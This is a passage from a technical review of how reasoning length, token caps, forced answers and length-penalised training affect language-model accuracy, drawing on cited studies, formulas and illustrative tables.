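With a 5% chance of a mistake per link, accuracy is 95% for neighboring lights and 83% for lights four links apart. With a 20% chance, the figures are 80% and 56%.

To imitate the time limit, the researchers trained small language models on the same task. These models pass each token through eight layers and normally take their prediction from the last. Taking it from an earlier layer reduces the computation per step but not the number of steps. Predictions from the fourth and sixth layers resembled those of people with and without the time limit, respectively. The researchers note that the human results might also be explained by careful reasoning that the deadline cut short.

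If their account is right, hurried people take every step but less carefully. A token budget can't make a model do this. A model with a small budget takes fewer steps, and each token still passes through all the layers, so a token count misses part of what time measures in people. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the comparison. The model's prediction settles in the early layers for some tokens and keeps changing until the late layers for others. On four mathematics and science benchmarks, the share of late-settling tokens tracked accuracy better than trace length did.

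### Latency-response theory

Test designers have long used response times to improve their estimates of students' ability. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, adapted one of their methods to language models, with reasoning length in place of time. It has two equations, for model i and question j:

Probability of a correct answer = Φ(aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ)

log(reasoning length) = ωⱼ − φⱼτᵢ + random error

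θ is the model's ability and τ is its speed, so a high τ means short reasoning. For each question, a higher b means the question is easier, ω sets its usual reasoning length, a sets how strongly it separates able models from weak ones, and φ sets how strongly it separates fast models from slow ones. Across models, ability and speed each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ.

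This correlation makes length informative about ability. Suppose ρ is −0.8 and a model is known to be one standard deviation slower than average. Before the model answers any questions, the best estimate of its ability is 0.8 instead of 0, and the variance of that estimate is 0.36 instead of 1.

Xu and colleagues fitted the equations to more than 80 open models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. On every set, the more capable models produced longer reasoning. When they predicted whether a model would get an unseen question right, using reasoning length cut the average error from 0.269 to 0.183. Using length can also change how models rank. On AIME25, the hardest set, one Qwen model solved 15 problems with an average reasoning length of 5,168, and another solved 14 with an average of 5,922. The standard method, which uses only right and wrong answers, ranks the first model higher,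 but latency-response theory reverses the order.

That ranking shows the risk of inferring too much from length. The theory describes how ability and length correlate across models that chose their own length. It doesn't imply that a given model would do better if it wrote more, or worse under a cap, and its estimate of ability would be wrong for a model trained to be concise. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models reason at length and still get hard problems wrong, which may violate the theory's assumption of a single correlation. Their finding is compatible with Wang's, because more capable models can write more in general even if a model's longest traces are often its failures.

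### Where the mapping fails

In the diffusion model, each moment brings a new and independent sample of evidence. A reasoning trace can draw only on the question and what the model has already learned. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) examined this difference with a task that suits the diffusion model well. They showed seven fairly small models a series of letters, usually 40, one at a time, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. Without reasoning, the models relied heavily on the last few letters and mostly did no better than guessing. With reasoning, they gave nearly equal weight to every letter.

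In the traces that the researchers inspected, the models typically went back through the letters and wrote out a count. The number of tokens grew steeply with the number of letters and fell only a little when one letter was well ahead. In a diffusion process, a clear lead would make the total reach the boundary much sooner. These models seem to have worked through the whole list, as a person counting on paper might, so a cap would stop them partway through the count.

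Dependence between samples also limits how much adding more of them improves accuracy. Suppose each sample favors the right answer, on average, by a quarter of its standard deviation. With 100 independent samples, the total points to the right answer 99% of the time. If every pair of samples has a correlation of 0.1, as might happen when one false memory affects every step, the 100 samples provide only as much information as about nine independent ones. Accuracy is then 78%, and no number of samples can raise it above 79%.

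*DART* (2025) reports that accuracy on ten mathematics problems followed an S-shape as reasoning grew longer, with a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. These look much like the starting time, rate and ceiling of the retrieval curve. But averaging can create the same shape. If each answer switches from wrong to right after a certain number of steps, and that number differs between problems, average accuracy climbs gradually even though accuracy on each problem jumps all at once. The same difficulty arises for human data if responses are a mixture of guesses and completed decisions, as in Ollman's model.

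The number of possible answers also matters. A blind guess is right half the time when there are two options, but almost never on an open question. In a two-choice task, a lower boundary can only turn right answers into wrong ones. On an open question, a tighter limit might also produce more abstentions, and the formulas don't predict how many.

In human experiments, people also know about the limit or get a signal to respond. An ordinary token cap cuts off the model's output without giving it either. Forcibly ending the reasoning trace and asking for an answer is much closer to the response-signal method. A request for brevity is closer to telling people to hurry, and models may ignore it. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), 29 open models were told to show no working, and they still answered at length a third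 of the time. The most accurate of the 36 models in the full study seemed to gain only 2.7 points from written reasoning when the comparison was a simple request for a bare answer. The gain was 16.0 points when, for the comparison, the researchers began the answer themselves and cut it off after a few words.

Tokens in the visible answer do not behave like human thinking time. The length of an answer partly determines how much it tells the reader, whereas a participant's button press carries the same information whether it takes one second or ten. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with an 80% chance of being true. Cutting it to four claims at random reduces the expected number of false claims from 2 to 0.8 but leaves expected factual precision at 80%. If the model instead keeps the four claims to which it assigns the highest confidence, precision may rise without any gain in knowledge.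 Neither change is a trade-off between speed and accuracy. If the model also does its working in the answer, a shorter answer can lose working as well as claims, and the score alone won't show which loss mattered.

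## What a hard token cap does to an answer

At any token cap, a response has finished with a right answer, finished with a wrong one, or not finished. Counting unfinished responses as wrong understates a model's ability, but leaving them out hides how often users get no answer.

### Right, wrong or unfinished

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, by Boen Jiang, Guanhua Fang and Wen Yu, illustrates all three outcomes with one problem. The researchers repeatedly asked the open model Qwen3-8B for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One response gave 97 after 1,478 tokens. Another miscalculated a remainder, rejected 97 and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing 43 when it reached the 4,096-token cap. A cap of 2,000 tokens would have cut off the second response before it gave the wrong answer, while still allowing the first to give the right one.

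Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and an evaluator looks at the results under two caps. The figures are invented.

| Cap | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 30 | 5 | 65 | 86% |
| 4,000 tokens | 70 | 20 | 10 | 78% |

The higher cap more than doubled the number of right answers, but accuracy among finished answers fell. It fell because the 55 responses that finished only under the higher cap were less accurate than the others, at 73% right, and not because any response got worse. The number of wrong answers rose from 5 to 20, so the hallucination ratio quadrupled.

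Medical statisticians have long used competing-risks models for patients who may die of one of several causes or still be alive when a study ends. Jiang, Fang and Yu apply the same method to tokens. The hazard h₁(t) is the rate at which responses still unfinished at token t finish with a right answer, and h₂(t) is the rate at which they finish with a wrong one. The survival function gives the share of responses still unfinished:

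S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du)

The shares that have finished with a right answer (k = 1) or a wrong one (k = 2) are:

Fₖ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u)hₖ(u) du

F₁, F₂ and S always add up to 1, and accuracy among finished answers is F₁/(F₁ + F₂).

If the hazards in the invented example are constant up to 1,000 tokens and constant again between the two caps, h₁, the hazard for right answers, rises slightly from 0.37 to 0.45 per 1,000 tokens, while h₂, the hazard for wrong answers, nearly triples from 0.06 to 0.17. If the ratio between the two hazards had stayed the same, accuracy among finished answers would have been the same at both caps.

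Records made under one cap also show what any lower cap would have produced, since the cap doesn't affect the text before the cutoff, but they can't show what a higher cap would have.

The researchers collected ten responses from each of ten open models to 2,787 competition mathematics problems, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. They turned off the separate reasoning mode and told the models to work step by step, so nearly all the working was in the visible answer. For every model, the rate of right answers rose early and then fell. For five of the ten, the rate of wrong answers eventually overtook it, so a response that finished very late was more likely to be wrong than right. The fitted statistical model predicts individual results only moderately well. On new questions, its squared error was about 9% lower than that of a version that ignored the question and the number of tokens already written.

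The table shows the raw counts for four of the models on the 1,387 questions that the researchers kept for testing.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 0.2% | 78.0% |

Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B gave almost the same share of right answers, but Qwen3 14B gave more than five times as many wrong ones. A higher cap might help Qwen3.5 9B a lot, but it could hardly help Qwen3 14B, which finished 99% of its responses.

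### One allowance for reasoning and answer

A cap can do more damage when it also covers a separate reasoning trace, because the trace can use up the allowance before the visible answer begins. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Fuel Gauge*, note that a trace can easily reach 28,000 tokens when the expected answer has only about 1,000. A cap of 20,000 tokens would leave the user with no answer, even though the answer alone would easily fit. Developers can't know a trace's length beforehand, but Yang and colleagues trained a small network to estimate from a model's hidden states how much of its reasoning remained.

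Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, express the effect of a shared cap as a weighted average. F(b) is the share of responses that finish within b tokens, α is their accuracy, and β is the accuracy of the responses that the cap cuts off:

Accuracy(b) = αF(b) + β(1 − F(b))

In one test, Qwen3-8B answered school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. With its reasoning mode on and a cap of 512 tokens, the model finished 37.4% of its responses, and 99.0% of those were right. The scoring program found a right answer in 31.8% of the unfinished responses, for an overall accuracy of 56.9%. With reasoning mode off, the model reached 93.1% under the same cap and used only 152 tokens on average. Reasoning mode did not catch up until the cap was 2,048 tokens. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it was still behind at that cap, with 54.8% against 68.4%, and slightly ahead at 4,096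 tokens, with 71.0% against 68.6%.

Easy problems tend to finish first, so the 99.0% figure doesn't mean that finishing makes an answer reliable. The 31.8% figure comes from lenient scoring. If the scoring program found no final answer, it took the last number in the text, where a user would have seen an unfinished calculation, or nothing if the service hides the trace.

Nie and colleagues also report that the penalty grows with model size, but the newer models' longer traces explain their results better than size does. At 512 tokens with reasoning, a 27-billion-parameter model from the newer Qwen3.5 family scored only 18.4%, and a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family did no better, at 15.5%. In a smaller test on 120 problems, a 32-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen3 family scored 60.0%, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter one.

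An evaluator can check whether a cap is distorting a score by looking at the truncation rate, the share of responses that reach the cap. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a cap of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of responses and accuracy was 51.6%. At 512 tokens the figures were 3.0% and 92.0%, and at 1,024 they were 0.2% and 93.2%. Once the truncation rate is close to zero, the remaining errors have other causes.

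Very high caps seldom affect answers. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) used a cap of 65,536 tokens, and only 31 of 45,000 responses reached it. At least 25 of those ended in an exactly repeating loop, which more tokens would probably not have fixed. In *GVS5H* (2026), a study of programming tasks, two GPT-5.6 models never reached a cap of 128,000 tokens in 500 single-call runs each. But the smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached that cap, and raising it to 250,000 improved the model's score by 3.2 points.

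### Phi-4 with and without reasoning training

Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning are the same size, but only Phi-4-reasoning was trained to write long reasoning. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested both on 14 simple tasks, such as sorting a list, dividing two numbers and counting the even numbers in a list.

| Model | Average tokens, normal limit | Accuracy, normal limit | Accuracy, 1,024-token cap |
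|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 379 | 78.9% | not reported |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 6,066 | 72.2% | 53.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 6,781 | 69.5% | 44.3% |

Phi-4-reasoning lost 18.7 points under the cap. It was already 6.7 points behind plain Phi-4 without the cap, so the cap isn't responsible for the whole gap between them. Plain Phi-4's average response is well under 1,024 tokens, so the cap would probably have cut off few of its answers. Srivastava and colleagues say that models without reasoning training stayed relatively stable under such limits.

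Under the cap, Phi-4-reasoning's responses averaged 1,013.5 tokens, so nearly all must have reached the limit or come close. Many of its correct answers therefore probably came from unfinished responses. The scoring program first searches for a boxed answer, then for phrases such as "the answer is," and finally checks the last lines. As with GSM8K, the score may overstate how many usable answers a person would have received.

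Srivastava and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can't adapt their effort to a limit. The published prompts don't mention a limit, though, so the models had nothing to adapt to. In one example outside the benchmark, Qwen3-32B had 512 tokens to find the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18. Its output contained the correct steps, then expressions of doubt, then the wrong answer, 12. Without the tight limit, it gave the correct answer, 6, and used 4,523 tokens. This example shows that a model can fail to give a result it has almost reached, but not how often this happens.

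The effect of a tight cap varies greatly between models. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested four models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a tenth of the tokens they normally needed. The OpenAI and DeepSeek models solved none, while Grok solved 83%. Gemini solved 67% without written reasoning but only 17% when its reasoning was cut short. *Broken Chains* suggests that incomplete reasoning can mislead a model. Responses that contained no answer would also lower the score, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

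### Stopping early and forcing an answer

A developer can avoid an empty response by ending the reasoning shortly before the cap and making the model answer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this as one form of budget forcing. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a plain cutoff in 30 open models. When 25 tokens remained, the software added "Time's Up!" and the start of a sentence giving the final answer. The prompt had told the models that this might happen. Forced answers were more accurate until the budget was large enough for the plain cutoff to match or overtake them. Even at large budgets, the two methods' accuracy on MATH-500 could differ by up to 5%.

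The order of the answer and the working also mattered. With a forced answer and a limit of 175 tokens per GSM8K problem, plain Phi-4 scored 51.2% when the prompt asked for step-by-step work and 88.0% when it asked for a quick answer first and checks afterwards. When the answer comes first, a cutoff removes checks instead of the answer.

In *Answer Delivery Under a Shared Token Budget* (October 2026), Chang, Gao and colleagues separated the effects of stopping early from those of forcing an answer. They gave two small reasoning models the same 100 GSM8K problems and a cap of 2,048 tokens. One policy let the model run until it finished or reached the cap, then took its last boxed answer. Another stopped at the first valid boxed number. To force an answer, the software waited until token 1,984 and, if no valid boxed number had appeared, closed the reasoning and wrote "Final answer:" followed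 by an open box. This text used nine tokens, leaving the model 55 before the cap.

| Policy | Qwen3-4B-Thinking: right, wrong, none | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: right, wrong, none |
|---|---|---|
| Run to the end or the cap | 83, 3, 14 | 80, 8, 12 |
| Stop at the first boxed number | 82, 4, 14 | 80, 8, 12 |
| Force an answer near the cap | 91, 9, 0 | 87, 13, 0 |
| Stop at the first boxed number, or force one | 90, 10, 0 | 87, 13, 0 |

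Forcing an answer raised accuracy by 8 points for the Qwen model and 7 for the DeepSeek model, but it also replaced missing answers with wrong numbers in 6 and 5 cases. The net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, rose by only 2 points for each model. On questions that previously had no answer, the models were right 57% and 58% of the time, compared with 95% and 91% when they produced a boxed number without being forced, under the first-number policy. A user who sees only the number can't tell whether it was forced.

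Stopping at the first boxed number saved about 14% of the DeepSeek model's tokens but only 2% of the Qwen model's, and it lost one answer that the Qwen model would otherwise have got right. In a repeat with different random draws, forcing an answer produced gains of 7 and 10 points. One DeepSeek response still counted as missing because the program couldn't read the mixed number and unit that the model put in the box.

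Little of the gain came from finding answers already present in the text. When Chang and colleagues took the last number in any response without a valid boxed answer, they recovered only one more right answer for each model in the main run. The final prompt may have led the models to complete a nearly finished calculation, but the study can't establish this. It covers only two models and one set of simple problems, and the 95% intervals for the gains are 3 to 14 points and 2 to 12 points.

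Forcing a model to answer early can also change its answers systematically. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) stopped models partway through language questions involving the word "some," which people often take to mean "some but not all." EXAONE-Deep accepted that interpretation in 61.5% of cases after 128 tokens of reasoning, but in 17.9% by the end of its reasoning.

### Separate allowances

Splitting the budget reserves tokens for the answer from the start. In the version Nie and colleagues tested, the model first tries to answer without reasoning. If it doesn't finish, it gets an allowance for reasoning. If the reasoning also reaches its limit, the software passes the partial trace to a new call with its own allowance and reasoning mode turned off.

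Splitting the token budget, with 2,048 tokens for reasoning, gave 67.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 55.0% for a similar procedure that used a shared budget. Both used about 1,600 output tokens on average. With 4,096 tokens for reasoning, the gain was only 2.2 points, because more traces finished without help. In an earlier test on 106 hard problems where every trace had been cut off, splitting the budget raised accuracy from 10.4% to 35.8%. The partial reasoning was clearly useful, but nearly two thirds of those problems still had no correct answer.

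Even with a split budget, reasoning doesn't always improve results. With 2,048 tokens, the model did slightly better with its reasoning mode off, at 68.4%. The second call also has to process the partial trace as input, which adds computation. Training a model to reason more briefly, as in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, avoids much of the problem because more traces finish without being cut off.

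### From mathematics to factual questions

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where final answers are easy to check and problems often take many steps. The same pattern appears in some other kinds of reasoning. Nie and colleagues tested five tasks on subjects such as dates, logic and cause and effect. With 256 tokens, accuracy was 33.3 points higher without reasoning than with it, and reasoning caught up between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. A cap of 2,048 tokens cut off 35.5% or 41.9% of a very small Qwen model's traces, depending on how it was trained. Neither study tests recall of isolated facts.

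When a token cap covers both reasoning and the answer, a long reasoning trace can leave too few tokens for the answer on factual questions as well as mathematics problems. A reasoning model can therefore fail to state a fact it would otherwise get right. The size of the loss may be very different for the two kinds of question. A name or a date takes only a few tokens, so a model that answers directly will rarely reach a cap. For a reasoning model, the loss depends on how long its traces are on factual questions, which can't be determined from mathematics scores.

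Forcing an answer is riskier for factual recall than for calculation. A half-finished calculation may contain nearly everything needed for the result, but a half-finished attempt to recall a birthday may contain only a guess. If only 4 of 14 forced answers were right, the model's net score (right answers minus wrong ones) would fall by 6. A prompt that opens with "Final answer:" also makes "I don't know" a less likely response.

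The competing-risks model can include abstention as a third way to finish, with its own hazard h₃ and share F₃, so that F₁, F₂, F₃ and S add up to 1. An evaluator should count abstentions separately from unfinished responses, because "I don't know" is evidence of what the model knows, whereas a cutoff shows only that the response was too long. With a higher cap, an unfinished response might become a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, and mathematics tests that always require a number give little evidence of how often each would happen.

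In an answer of several paragraphs, a hard token cap removes whatever would have come last. It does not change the claims before the cutoff, true or false, but the reader may be misled if the missing part included a correction or an exception to one of them.

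## Reasoning length and accuracy on problems that can be worked out

A model that finishes every response can still reason too little or too much. On sums, logic puzzles and other problems whose answers follow from the question, writing out the steps often raises accuracy, but several studies find that accuracy peaks at some length and then falls. Much of the evidence for the fall comes from comparing reasoning traces that happened to differ in length, so it is weak evidence about the effect of imposing a limit.

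### Why written steps help

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence before producing the next token. Following a ball through 30 swaps between cups takes 30 operations, each depending on the one before. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, that position becomes part of its input, and the layers have to handle only one swap at a time.

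*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that written steps let simplified models with a fixed number of layers and low numerical precision solve more problems. Without written steps, such a model cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of 1s. With T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), steps that grow only with the logarithm of the input's length add little to what a model can solve, while steps that grow in proportion to the length add more on sequential problems. For an input of 1,000 symbols, that is roughly 10 steps versus 1,000. Both results concern what a model could compute with suitable weights, and training may not find those weights.

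Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, looked for the same dependence in 15 real models on ten tasks, such as tracking shuffled objects. They separately varied how many steps each problem needed and how many states the system could be in. The response length at which a model was most accurate had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps, but only 0.23 with the number of states. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compared prompts that shorten reasoning in different ways. Its results suggest that each question also has a sharp minimum length, below which the model fails.

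### A formal account of the best length

A minimum length doesn't explain why accuracy would fall again later. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, offer an explanation based on adding up a string of numbers. The sum has T plus signs, and the model works through it in N equal steps, each covering T/N of them. A step can go wrong in two ways. The model may write down the wrong sub-problem, with probability T/C, where C is the greatest difficulty it was trained to handle. Or it may get the sub-problem's answer wrong, with probability T/(NM), where M is the model's capability. If every step must be right, then:

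Accuracy = α[(1 − T/C)(1 − T/(NM))]ᴺ

The constant α does not depend on N. More steps make each calculation easier, but they also give the model more chances to write down the wrong sub-problem. The table shows the formula's results for invented values, with C = 1,500 and α = 1.

| Steps | T = 30, M = 50 | T = 60, M = 50 | T = 60, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.1% | 14.7% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 19.1% | 45.3% |
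| 5 | 47.7% | 20.7% | 43.0% |
| 12 | 42.4% | 17.3% | 33.1% |
| 24 | 33.5% | 11.0% | 20.4% |

The best number of steps is:

N* = TZ/(M(Z + 1)), with Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e)

W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which recovers w from the value of weʷ. The formula gives 3.4 steps for the first column, 5.0 for the second and 2.5 for the third. Harder sums need more steps, and a more capable model needs fewer.

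The decline depends on the assumption that every extra step carries the same risk of a wrong sub-problem. If that risk were zero, more steps would always help, and accuracy in the first column would rise toward 55%. The formula also doesn't account for corrections. Real traces contain checks and second attempts, which Wu and colleagues treat as just another way of dividing up the task. In the formula, ten extra steps used to find and correct a mistake only add ten more chances to make one.

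To test the account, Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on such sums and controlled the number of steps directly, using a token that set how much each step covered. As the number of steps increased, accuracy rose and then fell. It peaked at more steps for longer sums and at fewer steps for models with more layers. When they trained one model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, it came to use the most accurate number of steps, five for a sum with 24 plus signs, and got 96% right.

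Their evidence from ordinary models is weaker. On the hardest level of a mathematics dataset, the best length was 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 steps for one with 72 billion. For the larger model, accuracy was as much as 40 points higher at the best length than at the longest. But the researchers had only 60 solutions per question, spread over many lengths, and picked the best length after seeing the results. Some length would look good by chance, so the true gap is probably smaller. They also measured length in steps, and a large model may put more tokens into each step.

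Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, give a different argument that accuracy peaks as reasoning gets longer. They treat an answer as a choice among m options and argue that the error grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d measures how many dimensions the inputs vary in. Reasoning splits one large choice into several small ones, whose errors add up. With d = 3 and 4,096 possible answers, a single choice has a relative error of 256, compared with 15.1 for six four-way choices and 19.0 for twelve two-way choices. The best split has about e^(d/2) options per step, or 4.5 in this example, and dividing the task further increases the error. With only four possible answers, splitting the choice into two two-way choices raises the error from 2.5 to 3.2. These figures are upper bounds and assume that no two lines of reasoning lead to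 the same answer. Nadgir and colleagues also dispute the link between difficulty and length, because they argue that the gain from reasoning depends on the number of possible answers and on d.

### Hard questions and long traces

Models write more on harder questions and get more of them wrong. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave models 21 types of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%, while its average output rose from about 4,150 tokens to 19,900. Kimi K2 averaged 61,300 tokens on the hardest puzzles and solved 1% of them. A plot of accuracy against tokens would slope steeply down, but the puzzles also got harder as the outputs got longer. Such a slope can appear even if more reasoning would help on every question, as with people's slow answers.

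Question difficulty confounds many reported averages of response length. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, tested two small reasoning models on a mathematics dataset and found that wrong responses averaged over 6,000 tokens and right ones under 3,000. Part of that gap arises because the wrong responses come mostly from harder questions. A developer who capped responses at 3,000 tokens because of the gap would cut off many correct responses to hard questions.

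### Repeated attempts at the same question

Comparing several attempts at the same question controls for difficulty. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four open models answer each question 20 times, then scored the attempt with the shortest reasoning trace, the one with the longest, and one picked at random. The questions came from three 30-problem mathematics competitions and from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table gives average accuracy on the mathematics problems.

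| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The shortest traces used 31% to 48% fewer tokens than random ones. The results for the longest traces exclude attempts that never finished, so a length cap alone doesn't explain them. On the science questions, the shortest trace beat a random one by a smaller margin, 1 to 4 points for three models, and DeepSeek-R1 did 0.4 points worse with the shortest. The shortest trace also did slightly worse in a few individual competitions, though one problem in a competition is worth 3.3 points.

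Very short attempts can be less accurate than slightly longer ones. Su and colleagues ranked ten attempts per question by length. Across the four combinations of two models and two datasets, accuracy peaked once at the shortest attempt, twice at the second shortest and once at the fourth shortest.

A bad attempt may be long because of its error. A model that takes a wrong turn can run into a contradiction, go back and try something else, which adds tokens, and cutting the trace short doesn't undo the wrong turn. Hassid and colleagues counted words that suggest backtracking, such as "wait" and "alternatively." On mathematics, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 95 of them in correct traces and 352 in incorrect ones. Those averages mix easy and hard questions, but in nearly all the comparisons, correct traces also contained fewer such words than incorrect traces of similar length.

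Developers can use this pattern without knowing its cause. Hassid and colleagues ran several attempts in parallel, stopped the rest once the first few finished, and took a majority vote among those that had finished. Voting among the first three beat voting among all the attempts at every computing budget they tried, and was up to 33% faster. For the Nemotron model, taking the first attempt to finish could match an ordinary vote with up to 40% fewer reasoning tokens. Unlike a limit on the length of a single attempt, this method chooses among attempts that the model was free to make at any length.

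Lee and colleagues also selected responses by length. They predicted the best length for each problem from its number of steps and states, then kept only responses close to that length. Accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 96.3% to 97.5% for o3-mini, and stayed the same for Llama-3.1-8B. The peaks they found in accuracy are also only correlations with length, since they never told a model how long to reason. Where possible, they used a setting that normally produces the same response every time, so lengths differed largely because the problems did. Comparing problems with equal numbers of steps and states only partly removes this confound.

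### Changing the length directly

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning length in two ways, using the same tasks, which they designed to expose failures that ordinary benchmarks miss. First, they asked models for different amounts of reasoning by setting a token budget or an effort level. Second, they let each model answer five times without requesting a particular length, then ranked the attempts by length.

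One task begins by stating that you have an apple and an orange, continues with irrelevant statements about probability, and ends with the question of how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both designs. When irrelevant computer code replaced the probability statements, a larger reasoning budget lowered its accuracy to about 80%. With more reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3 resisted distraction by the probability statements, and its accuracy improved on the version with code.

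The two designs need separate treatment because looking only at attempts where the models chose how long to reason would have exaggerated the harm from a larger budget. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest when it chose the length, but it did not fall like this when the model was asked to reason more. On logic puzzles, all three models also did worse on longer attempts when they chose the length. Under requested budgets, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered, while o3's changes were mostly within the margin of error.

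The intervention also has weaknesses. Requested budgets changed the actual length only modestly, so a flat result may mean the model barely reasoned for longer. The lowest setting for Claude and DeepSeek turned reasoning off, and the prompts used words such as "ultrathink," which could affect more than length.

In their reasoning traces, the models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant material and tried to use it. When a trivial question was worded like the birthday paradox, they applied the paradox's solution. In another task, the models predicted grades from students' habits. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, which correlate with grades at 0.73 in the data. As it reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which predict grades less well. A few worked examples in the prompt largely removed the problem.

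These findings do not mean that long reasoning is harmful in general. Gema and colleagues found no decline in accuracy on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM8K. When Arthur raised the effort level of gpt-oss-20b, accuracy improved most on the questions that people found hardest.

Newer models can also lose accuracy when something makes them reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put irrelevant text from Shakespeare's plays before a problem. On olympiad mathematics, this shortened Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning trace from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. In two models they tested in more detail, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems. On easier mathematics, another Qwen model reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner, but the part of the trace after that answer shrank by 36%, and most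 of the reasoning lost was checking.

Checks don't always change the result. When Gemini 3 Flash answered science questions as the second turn of a conversation, it used 74% fewer reasoning tokens than when it answered them alone, but lost less than one point of accuracy. The added text may also harm a model's work in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shorter reasoning. Even when Rodionov and colleagues forced extra checks, the checks worked less well with irrelevant text present.

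### Training for shorter reasoning

Developers can make a model's usual reasoning shorter by training it with a reward that includes a cost for length. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025), a wrong response earns nothing and a correct one earns:

Reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean)/standard deviation)

Here α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The function σ maps any value to the range from 0 to 1. The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the model's correct responses to the same question, so the penalty isn't larger for hard questions just because they need more tokens.

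With α at 0.2, a correct response earns a reward of 0.90 if it is of average length, 0.95 if it is one standard deviation shorter, and 0.85 if it is one standard deviation longer. Any correct response still earns more than any wrong one, but a less accurate model can earn a higher average reward by writing shorter responses. For example, a model that always wrote the shorter responses and got 73% right would earn slightly more on average than one that always wrote the longer responses and got 80% right.

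Arora and Zanette applied this method to a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, using only 100 steps of reinforcement learning. On the MATH dataset, traces became 30% shorter with a 1% loss of accuracy. On the easier GSM8K problems, they became about 50% shorter with similar accuracy, and on the much harder AIME competition problems, 16% shorter with slightly higher accuracy. A good deal of the original model's reasoning was unnecessary, especially on easy problems. The savings depend on how wordy the original model was, so a model that already reasons concisely may lose more accuracy.

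Simpler training methods can also shorten responses without much loss of accuracy. Su and colleagues trained a model to prefer its shorter responses without checking whether they were right. Accuracy stayed fairly high, and most of the reduction in length came from wrong responses, though correct ones also shrank by 10% to 25%. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions, using the shortest, the longest or a random one of ten solutions to each problem. Training on the shortest gave 57.9% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 56.3% for random and 56.0% for longest, and made the model's reasoning 6% shorter than training on random solutions did. The accuracy gain is far smaller than the gap between short and long attempts at the same question, as one would expect if long reasoning is often a symptom of failure.

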